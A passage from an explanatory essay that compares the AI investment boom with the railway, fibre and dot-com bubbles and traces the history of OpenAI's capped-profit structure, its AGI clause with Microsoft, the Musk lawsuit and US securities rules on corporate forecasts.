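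Odlyzko's figures show why ordinary shareholders did so badly. In the official forecasts, annual profit was about 7 per cent of the money invested, assuming running costs would take 40 per cent of revenue. Construction then cost about 50 per cent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 per cent lower, and running costs took half of it. Together, these errors reduce a 7 per cent return to about 2.5 per cent, less than the 3 per cent investors could get from government bonds. No single error was outrageous, but the planned profit was too small to cover all three.

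### Delusion or short sight

Odlyzko believes investors suffered a collective delusion. Railways earned £6 million in 1845, and he calculates that the prices and building plans only made sense if revenue reached about £60 million, over 10 per cent of the British economy, by around 1850. Railways earned £15 million in 1852. Hardly anyone did the ordinary arithmetic of adding up the forecasts for all the separate lines and asked whether the country could buy so much transport.

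Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, judges investors less harshly. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared the dividend yields (dividends divided by share prices) of established railways with those of banks, canals, gas companies and other businesses, allowing for differences in size and risk. If investors overvalued railways, they should have accepted lower yields on them, and they seemed to do so in 80 of the weeks. But the apparent overpricing disappeared once Campbell also allowed for how much each company's dividends grew over the next few years, because investors had correctly predicted the near future but not what came after it.

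Competition from the new lines followed. Between 1843 and 1846, passenger receipts at the ten largest railways rose by 41 per cent, while their mileage rose by 25 per cent. Between 1847 and 1850, their total receipts rose by 44 per cent and their mileage by 110 per cent, so each mile earned about a third less.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Campbell tested how investors priced old railways that already paid dividends, so his results are weak evidence on whether it was sensible to authorise thousands of miles of new ones. They mainly disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the trouble. Campbell thinks it was hard to forecast. Odlyzko thinks investors could have been certain by the middle of 1846, and he cites a widely read survey that October in which the science writer Dionysius Lardner set out the problem. By then, however, share prices had been falling for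 a year. Odlyzko admits that his argument is less conclusive for the summer of 1845, so it is a stronger case against the people who kept building than against those who bought when prices peaked.

Investors who remembered the railway boom of the 1830s also had good reason to ignore the sceptics in 1845. The earlier boom had looked just as mad, and sceptics had forecast ruin then too. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes it as wildly speculative but ultimately profitable for investors.

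A third account blames fraud. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) discusses the accounting scholar R. A. Bryer's theory that wealthy Londoners used the boom to swindle middle-class investors in the provinces. Campbell and Turner's evidence doesn't fit this theory well. They found that railway directors and promoters had invested a great deal of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. There was plenty of crooked accounting, but it can't explain why honestly run railways also disappointed their shareholders.

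Investors in Anthropic have so far behaved much like the railway investors Campbell studied, paying prices that rose roughly in step with recent revenue. Pricing this way would not protect them if growth slows after a few years, just as it did not protect the Victorians.

### The internet traffic myth

In the second half of the 1990s, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable across much of the United States. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened the industry to more competition, and nearly everyone in it believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came mainly from executives at UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet networks and belonged to the telecoms company WorldCom. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a book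 published in 2000 that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days.

Traffic had grown at about that pace in 1995 and 1996, but then it slowed. In 1998 Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, both then at AT&T's research laboratories, estimated that traffic was roughly doubling every year. At that rate it would grow 16 times in four years, whereas doubling every 100 days would mean growing about 12.5 times in one year and about 25,000 times in four.

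If companies build for the faster rate and demand grows at the slower one, they need only about 16 per cent of their capacity after one year and 2.5 per cent after two. In May 2000, UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, still predicted that traffic would grow at least a million-fold in five years. American networks carried very roughly 20,000 terabytes a month at the time. At a million times that volume, every American would have been downloading about 200 megabits a second, day and night, enough to watch 40 high-definition films at once. Late that year, the writer George Gilder said that fibre was changing culture, economics and politics more than the computer had, according to Bloomberg's *‘I Believe It’s a Bubble’* (2025).

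Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks at about $100 billion. Much of the fibre stayed dark, with no equipment connected to send light through it. Dubach, in *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year*, cites an estimate from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that companies used only 7 per cent of fibre capacity during the boom. This figure somewhat exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than the fibre, so a sensible company lays more strands than it needs. Better equipment also kept increasing how much data each strand could carry.

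Equipment makers helped pay for the boom by lending to their own customers. A supplier might lend a telecoms company $100 million to buy $100 million of the supplier's equipment, and record the sale immediately. If the customer failed, the supplier lost the loan and any future orders. By the autumn of 2000, Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent's shares fell from a peak of about $84 in 1999 to less than a dollar in 2002. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, after admitting it had hidden billions of dollars in costs.

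In AI, the nearest equivalent to the traffic figures is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Google announced in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. This number can be misused even if it is accurate, because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Token counts can therefore grow much faster than the number of tasks customers want done or the amount they will pay.

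AI investors have better evidence than investors in fibre had. Each network operator in the 1990s could see only its own traffic and relied on UUNET for figures on the rest, whereas Anthropic has published its revenue in a prospectus. Andreessen Horowitz estimates that 80 per cent of AI chips are in use. The firm invests heavily in AI, and its estimate counts a chip as in use even when a lab rents it with investors' money. But even after a generous allowance for both, the figure is far above the 7 per cent for fibre.

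### Adding ".com" to the name

Companies that change almost nothing except how they present themselves offer a cleaner test of whether a story moves prices. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that adopted internet names, mostly ending in ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74 per cent more than the market or similar shares. Companies with hardly any internet business gained about as much as those that worked online, and Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the gains faded afterwards. They concluded that a mere association with the internet could make a company permanently more valuable.

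The word "permanently" was premature, because the sample ended months before the crash of March 2000. Rau and other colleagues later found that companies gained by dropping their internet names after the boom. Most of the companies in the first study were also small, and a few eager buyers can move a small company's share price a lot. Still, the result is hard to explain unless investors were responding to the name itself, since a new name alone brings in no customers.

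Researchers could repeat the study with companies that have added "AI" to their names, especially those that do little AI work. A similar jump in share prices would show that the label attracts money to small companies. It would be much weaker evidence about the hyperscalers, which do most of the spending. Facebook's shares rose only about 1.5 per cent on the day in October 2021 when it renamed itself Meta, after the virtual world it planned to build, and lost almost two thirds of their value the following year.

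### Why some technologies have bubbles and others don't

Studies of famous bubbles can't show what causes bubbles, because episodes without a bubble may have had the same features. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), therefore started with 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, drawn from the literature on long waves of economic growth, and used old newspapers and share prices to find out which had attracted speculation. Then they tested their explanation on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery.

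Bubbles are common around important technologies, but far from universal. During the radio boom, shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Insulin saved the lives of many children but set off no speculation, and neither did polyester or the laser. Alina Sorescu and colleagues studied 51 innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in about 73 per cent of them.

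Goldfarb and Kirsch name four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty** about who will make money from the technology, and how. Department stores, radio makers and independent stations all ran broadcasts in the early 1920s, and nobody knew which of them would profit.
- **Pure plays**, which are companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology and whose shares people can buy.
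- **Narratives** that lead many investors to the same belief at the same time. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public.
- **Novice investors**, who are less likely to notice what they don't understand.

The best example is electric lighting, which was financed differently in Cleveland and London. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with electric arc lamps in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen who knew him or his backers funded his company and its offshoots, and mostly kept their shares. In London, anyone could buy shares in Brush's British company, and the stock exchange let buyers wait up to two weeks before paying. Investors put about £7 million into British electrical companies in the first five months of 1882. That May, Brush's British company lost £600,000 of its value in three days.

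Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition of a bubble weakens their conclusion. They call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices had joined in and a recognisable story accompanied it, so their bubbles have novices and stories by definition. The evidence for the other two conditions, uncertainty and pure plays, is more convincing because the definition doesn't require them.

The railway boom also complicates the model's account of novice investors. Goldfarb told Maryland Today, in *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, that the boom fitted the model well and had attracted a lot of new investors. But Campbell and Turner checked the official subscriber lists and found that clergymen and women, whom satirists mocked as gullible, provided only 1.2 per cent of the money. Merchants provided 31 per cent, and the richest 1 per cent of subscribers provided nearly a third. Experienced businessmen clearly financed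 the start of the largest bubble of the century, though some subscribers may have sold to less experienced buyers, who don't appear in the lists.

In 2025, the journalist Brian Merchant, who explains the framework in the podcast *The 4 Things You Need for a Tech Bubble*, asked Goldfarb to apply it to AI, and Goldfarb gave it an 8 on a scale from 0 to 8. The uncertainty is clear, since even the labs don't know whether they, the cloud companies or the chipmakers will keep most of the profits. The story about AI is as powerful as any in the sample. Pure plays were scarcer at first. Until November 2026, Anthropic raised its money privately from large investors who could inspect the business, much as Brush did in Cleveland. Now that it is listed, anyone can buy its shares, and the market looks more like London's in 1882.

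Novices are harder to count because Goldfarb and Kirsch include experienced investors who are new to a kind of asset and think they understand it. Nobody has ever owned a company that built AGI, so by that standard everyone who invests in AGI is a novice, and the condition cannot distinguish careful investors from reckless ones.

A high score is also little help in deciding when to sell. In the 2019 interview, Goldfarb said that a bubble was "certainly" forming in machine learning, with self-driving cars as his example, and that Tesla was probably overvalued. Nvidia was worth about $100 billion at the time and reached $4 trillion six years later. He may still be right about a crash, but an investor who acted on the warning would have missed one of the largest gains in stock market history. In October 2025, before most of the growth in AI revenue, Tech Brew (2025) asked three historians whether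 AI was in a bubble, and all three thought so.

### How the AI boom compares

The table compares AI with the two earlier booms. The AI column covers all capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, including some warehouses and foreign sites, so it slightly overstates the American share.

| | British railways | US long-distance fibre | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending compared with GDP | About 7% in 1847, roughly 30% over the whole boom | About 1% over the whole boom | About 2.5% in 2026, nearly 8% from 2024 to 2027 |
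| Who paid | Individuals, through partly paid shares | Shareholders, bondholders and equipment suppliers | Mainly profitable companies, with more and more debt and new shares |
| Life of the assets | Many decades | Decades for fibre, a few years for electronics | About six years for chips, 7 to 40 for data centres |
| Revenue during the boom | £6 million in 1845 | Large from phone calls, small from the internet | About $118 billion a year at Anthropic and OpenAI |

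AI spending is, relative to the size of the economy, far larger than spending in the fibre boom but well below that in the railway boom. Odlyzko equates the railway spending to $4–5 trillion in the American economy of about 2010. Victorian railway investors were also more exposed than today's AI investors. If Alphabet's data centres earn less than expected, its shareholders will still own its search business, whereas a family that had put its savings into an unprofitable railway still had to pay the next call on its shares.

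The biggest difference is how fast revenue grew. British railways took seven years to increase their revenue two and a half times, while Anthropic increased its revenue twelvefold in one year. This difference made the journalist Derek Thompson less confident that AI was a bubble. He wrote in 2026 that companies usually build too fast and revenue comes too slowly, but that AI combines historic spending with an equally historic surge in sales.

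Odlyzko's question to the railway investors, how much customers would have to pay in total, also applies to AI. Suppose 65 per cent of the five companies' $2.5 trillion for 2024 to 2027 buys equipment that lasts six years, as at Alphabet, and the rest buys buildings that last 20. To recover the money with a 10 per cent return, the companies need about $470 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take half of revenue, customers must pay roughly $930 billion a year.

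That equals about 3 per cent of American GDP, and many of the customers live outside the United States. It is far below the 10 per cent of the economy that railway investors were counting on. But it is about eight times the two leading labs' current revenue, and OpenAI's revenue has recently stopped growing. The hyperscalers can cover part of the sum with advertising and ordinary cloud services, but they have little time, because most of the equipment bought in 2026 will be due for replacement by about 2032.

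### Useful bubbles

Some economists think a crash would do less harm than it seems, because investors lose their money but society keeps what they built. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez describes a recurring pattern in which speculators pay for far more infrastructure than anyone needs, prices collapse, and other companies use the cheap infrastructure to spread the technology through the economy. William Janeway, a Cambridge economist and former venture capitalist, similarly argues that investors in a bubble can fund projects that a careful investor would refuse. Venture capitalists make the same case for AI (Fortune, 2025), though they can profit from a boom by selling before it ends.

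Railways are good evidence for this view. Britain's network eventually grew to about 24,000 miles, close to what the wildest enthusiasts of 1845 had imagined, but some 70 years later than they had hoped. Competing companies built wasteful duplicate lines, but Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planners would probably have done even worse, because they shared the mistaken ideas of the time. Much of the unused American fibre also came into use. New owners bought networks cheaply from bankrupt companies, and low prices for carrying data helped video services grow in the following decade.

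London's electric lighting boom left much less behind. After the crash, Parliament passed a restrictive law with the gas companies' support, and according to Goldfarb and Kirsch the city went without electric light well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had it. A bubble can discredit a technology as well as fund it. The argument also leaves out what investors would otherwise have done with their money. The economist Servaas Storm expects the end of the data-centre boom to be expensive for both shareholders and society.

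AI has a further problem, because chips lose value faster than railway tunnels while companies wait for customers. If a company spends $100 on the mix of equipment and buildings described earlier and the customers arrive five years late, that investment will be worth about $37. The same amount spent on fibre cable that lasts 25 years would still be worth $80. The $37 figure may be too high, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, and an old chip can become too expensive to run before it breaks. A glut of used chips would make computing very cheap for researchers and small companies, but only for a few years.

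The lasting parts of the AI boom are the buildings, power stations and grid connections. These are also among the slowest things to build, so a later wave of AI companies, or another industry, would benefit from having them. Trained models and the methods for making them also survive, particularly where developers have published them. So the useful-bubble argument applies to roughly a third of what a company like Alphabet spends on technical infrastructure, plus knowledge that never appears in its accounts as an asset.

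The damage from a crash depends heavily on who financed the boom. Janeway considers bubbles in shares much less dangerous than bubbles that spread to banks and other lenders, because shareholders can take a loss without setting off a chain of defaults. Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble* quotes him as saying that in AI "financial speculation is outpacing productivity gains". When the hyperscalers paid for data centres out of their own income, a crash would have hurt mainly their shareholders. They now also borrow to build them, which brings AI closer to the kind of bubble Janeway considers more dangerous.

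## Putting AGI into charters and contracts

For almost seven years, OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, had a contract in which billions of dollars depended on whether AGI had arrived, but they did not agree on what AGI meant.

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018 when it was still a nonprofit research lab, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clear enough for a mission statement but too vague for a contract, because it doesn't specify which work counts. Suppose office work earns 60 per cent of all pay, and AI outperforms people at 70 per cent of office work, measured by pay, and at no manual work. AI then outperforms people at 42 per cent of all paid work, which falls short of "most". If only office work counts, the figure is 70 per cent and AI meets the definition. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public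 definition as AI that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better, which excludes manual work and only requires AI to match humans.

In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Based on Dario Amodei's forecast of a year or two, Anthropic could have argued in early 2026 that it was close to qualifying. But the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI can always reply that the rival is not close enough or not careful enough.

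### Capped profits

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that a new legal structure would help OpenAI to pursue its mission and "in particular to raise more capital". In March OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

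An investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

A cap of 100 still left investors with an attractive bet. If an investment either pays the full cap after T years or pays nothing, it is worth making when the chance of success p satisfies

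p > (1 + r)ᵀ / m

where m is the cap and r the discount rate. With ten years to wait and a rate of 10 per cent, a cap of 100 requires only a 2.6 per cent chance of success. A cap of 6 requires 43 per cent. OpenAI had said it expected to lower the cap in later rounds, and *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that it was in "single digits now". Later investors therefore had to be much more confident of a large payoff than the first ones. The caps also became less strict in another way. The Economist reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would turn a cap of 100 into one of about 620 within ten years.

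Investors had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's duty to the charter came before their returns. OpenAI stated this in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. In a later notice, it advised investors to view their money in the spirit of a donation, and warned that it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion, even though anyone who took the notice literally had little reason to invest for profit, because the profit might be worthless if OpenAI succeeded completely.

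### The AGI clause

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in July 2019. OpenAI did not want to shift its focus to building a product, so it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would use the licences to pay for its work on AGI and could refuse any that conflicted with its mission. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording through its later versions.

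| Version | Who could declare AGI | Effect of a declaration | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft loses rights to later technology | OpenAI gains from a loose definition, Microsoft from a strict one |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, with a test of about $100 billion in profits | The same | OpenAI must first be able to pay its early investors |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights end, but it keeps a licence until 2032 | OpenAI saves money by declaring early, Microsoft gains from delay |
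| April 2026 | Nobody | None, because fixed dates apply | Neither gains by arguing about AGI |

Under the original terms, Microsoft was paying for research that could eventually end its licence. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board paying investors their capped return, saying "bye", and solving all of humanity's problems, after which nobody needed any Microsoft products.

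In practice the clause was more useful to OpenAI as a threat than as something to invoke. Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's computing power and would surely have gone to court if OpenAI had declared AGI. A judge would then have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

The profit test made the term more exact but defined it by profit. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under the 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. A system that cured diseases for free would fail this test, though a very profitable advertising system might pass. The test also required a forecast, since the systems only had to be able to earn the money. It mainly protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not end the licence until it was able to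 pay its backers in full.

*Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes the profit threshold differently, as a second way to trigger the clause rather than a condition for every declaration. The companies did not publish the contract, so outsiders could not tell whether the board could still declare AGI at its own discretion. Ticong adds that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

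By the summer of 2025 Microsoft was reportedly trying to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the negotiations. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) cites a Wired report that people at OpenAI had debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. If the report is right, the contract gave OpenAI a reason to keep its definition of AGI vague, even though a safeguard based on AGI needed the kind of measurement the paper proposed.

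Altman also changed how he talked about AGI that year. In January he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in the summer he called AGI "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, accused him of trying to avoid regulation. Goldman connects the change to the disappointing launch of GPT-5. The negotiations could be another reason, since Microsoft might have used anything Altman said about AGI.

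### From a panel to fixed dates

Microsoft had a strong position in these negotiations because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* puts the cost to OpenAI of missing the end-of-year deadline at up to $10 billion. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, the company could no longer declare AGI without verification by an independent panel of experts. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It could also pursue AGI alone or with others. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. In return, OpenAI could work with more partners, but it also signed its $250 billion cloud contract with Microsoft.

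A declaration would still have saved OpenAI a great deal of money by ending its revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly received 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. On revenue of $50 billion a year, that is $10 billion. Microsoft would have recovered only about $2.7 billion of this through its 27 per cent stake in OpenAI. The panel would therefore have had to settle a dispute worth billions a year to each side. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not disclose who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. The Decoder also reports that Altman said OpenAI wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came.

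On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement in response to OpenAI's announcement of new funding and partners, including Amazon. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Nobody outside the companies could check this because the definition was still secret.

The clause appears to have ended two months later. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before but subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies.

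The immediate cause of the new deal was a dispute about cloud services. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought such sales might break its contract with OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, negotiated the changes personally. The new deal let OpenAI sell through any cloud, but OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring AGI. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and stopped paying OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models.

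### What replaced the caps

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, describes the proposed nonprofit as a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman told staff that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. OpenAI thus dropped the caps as its story about AGI changed, though it also needed investors who could buy uncapped shares elsewhere.

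In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, which later funding rounds have reduced to roughly 22.5 per cent. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

An invented example shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose investors and employees could have claimed $300 billion in total before reaching their caps. The table shows how much the nonprofit would receive in each case, in billions of dollars and without the possible extra shares:

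| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 52 |
| 400 | 100 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 4,700 | 1,300 |

The nonprofit does better with shares than with the old caps only if OpenAI pays out less than about $405 billion. The move to shares therefore helps it if OpenAI is a fairly ordinary success and hurts it if AI transforms the economy, which is the case the caps were meant for. But if all the caps had risen by 20 per cent a year for ten years, the break-even point would have been about $2.5 trillion, so the old arrangement may have been worth less than it appeared.

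The attorneys general obtained other protections. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which Kathy Jennings agreed not to object:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
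- The company keeps the nonprofit's mission and uses the principles of the charter to carry it out.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors.
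- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not also be directors of the company.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set out his own conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) signed the day before the restructuring. Both states kept the option to sue if OpenAI broke its commitments.

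None of the listed conditions requires anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived, so the committee's power to stop a dangerous model is more practical than the AGI clause. But the committee has to be willing to use it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a possible counterexample, but a weak one, because it was soon reversed. Most of the nonprofit's directors can also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise.

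### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024 to enforce its founding promises. He argued that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and develop AI safely for everyone. He alleged that Altman and Brockman broke the trust and enriched themselves by building a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos.

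*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk asked the court to award up to $150 billion to charity and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. His expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave, whereas investors in the first capped round could have earned at most 100 times their money.

OpenAI (2026) told the court in April that four of Musk's original 26 claims remained against it on the eve of the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed three others because Musk had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. The charter declares a duty to humanity, but a person can't sue to enforce it merely as a member of the public, which makes the attorneys general more important.

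Evidence from both sides at the spring 2026 trial showed how early the founders had connected the mission with raising money. Molo questioned Brockman about an old journal entry, written in OpenAI's first years, which called creating a for-profit company without Musk "morally bankrupt". Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company, tried to merge it into Tesla, and stopped funding it when they refused. Musk testified that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and wouldn't give him a fair share of it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reports.

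This evidence suggests the founders believed that AGI would be enormously important and that they therefore needed far more money than donors would give. It doesn't support the idea that the mission was only a sales pitch to investors. But the same belief could justify almost any change to the structure that brought in more money for building AGI. The founders quarreled mostly about who would control and own the business, and much less about whether there should be one.

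On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI had pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, by his account, OpenAI removed the profit caps. In August 2024, however, Fortune (2024) still described the caps as in force. The Ringer (2026) notes that Musk's old tweets, emails and term sheets suggested he had felt betrayed years before 2023.

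The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. As of December 2026, the verdict still stood and no court had ruled on whether the founding promises were binding.

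Vague promises make this kind of defeat more likely. When a donor sues at the first sign of commercial activity, the organization may reply that its mission is intact and that the money will serve it. If he waits until the mission has clearly changed, the deadline for suing may have passed.

### A lost protection or an unworkable term

OpenAI's critics can argue that it bargained away real protections. In 2019 it promised that AGI would belong to a nonprofit and that most of the wealth would go to everyone. It later gave up its sole power to declare that AGI had been achieved when it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and the rest of the AGI clause when it wanted to sell through Amazon. It did not make either change because it had learned that AGI would be safer or easier to share than the founders had thought.

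The argument for replacing the AGI clause with fixed dates is that the clause could never have worked. The people who would declare AGI stood to gain or lose billions depending on their answer, and the reported profit test had nothing to do with safety. With fixed dates, both companies can plan, and OpenAI no longer has a contractual reason to declare AGI early or to avoid measuring it.

The defence is more convincing for the clause than for the caps. Even at its strongest, the clause controlled only who could sell AGI. OpenAI could have declared AGI, ended Microsoft's licence and still released a dangerous system itself. The caps were sums that an accountant could check, so the difficulty of defining AGI was no reason to abolish them. OpenAI had another reason, which was that investors were increasingly reluctant to accept limits that its rivals didn't impose.

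The companies could also have fixed the clause by publishing tests in advance and choosing judges with no financial interest in the result. The 2025 panel was a step in that direction, but it lasted only six months. Leaving the milestone undefined did the two companies little harm in 2019, when AGI seemed far away and OpenAI had almost no revenue. By 2025 both had so much to lose that a strict definition would have hurt OpenAI and a loose one would have hurt Microsoft. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that clearly meets the charter's definition, neither company will have to tell anyone that the system is AGI, and Microsoft will keep its licence for another four years.

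## What the law lets AI companies tell investors

OpenAI and Microsoft could keep their definition of AGI secret because it bound only the two of them. A company has less freedom when it describes its future to potential investors, because investors can sue over misleading statements and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can fine the company. But a chief executive usually takes less legal risk by predicting that AI will transform civilisation than by exaggerating what the company's product has already done.

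The main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, applies to private companies as well as listed ones. It forbids false or misleading statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Whoever brings the case must also show that the speaker either knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

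### One claim in three versions

Suppose a company sells software that answers telephone calls for banks. Its chief executive can make much the same claim in three ways:

| Statement | Category | Can shareholders sue if it proves wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI will change how the world does business." | Vague optimism | Almost never |
| "We expect our AI to answer half of our clients' calls without human help by 2028." | Forecast | Rarely, if he adds proper warnings |
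| "Our AI already answers half of our clients' calls without human help." | Present fact | Yes, if he knows the true figure is 5 per cent |

Lawyers call vague promotional claims puffery. Courts treat them as immaterial because nobody can check them, so a reasonable investor would not rely on them. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that JPMorgan Chase's claims about its integrity and risk management were too general to support a fraud case. AI labs' claims to be responsible are often just as general. It is doubtful that real investors ignore such claims, since buyers in the late 1990s paid more for companies that had merely added ".com" to their names. But a judge could answer that the law protects only reasonable investors.

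The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies' forecasts from shareholder lawsuits. Shareholders lose if the company identified the statement as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Several appeals courts treat these as separate defences, so good warnings can protect even an executive who privately doubted his forecast. But the warnings must fit the facts. A warning that clients might leave isn't enough if the company's largest client has already decided to leave. The Act restricts only private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case.

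The third version gets no such protection, even if the company adds a forecast to it. If the chief executive says that the AI already answers half the calls and will therefore answer 80 per cent by 2028, shareholders can still sue over the claim that it already answers half.

### What changes in a first share sale

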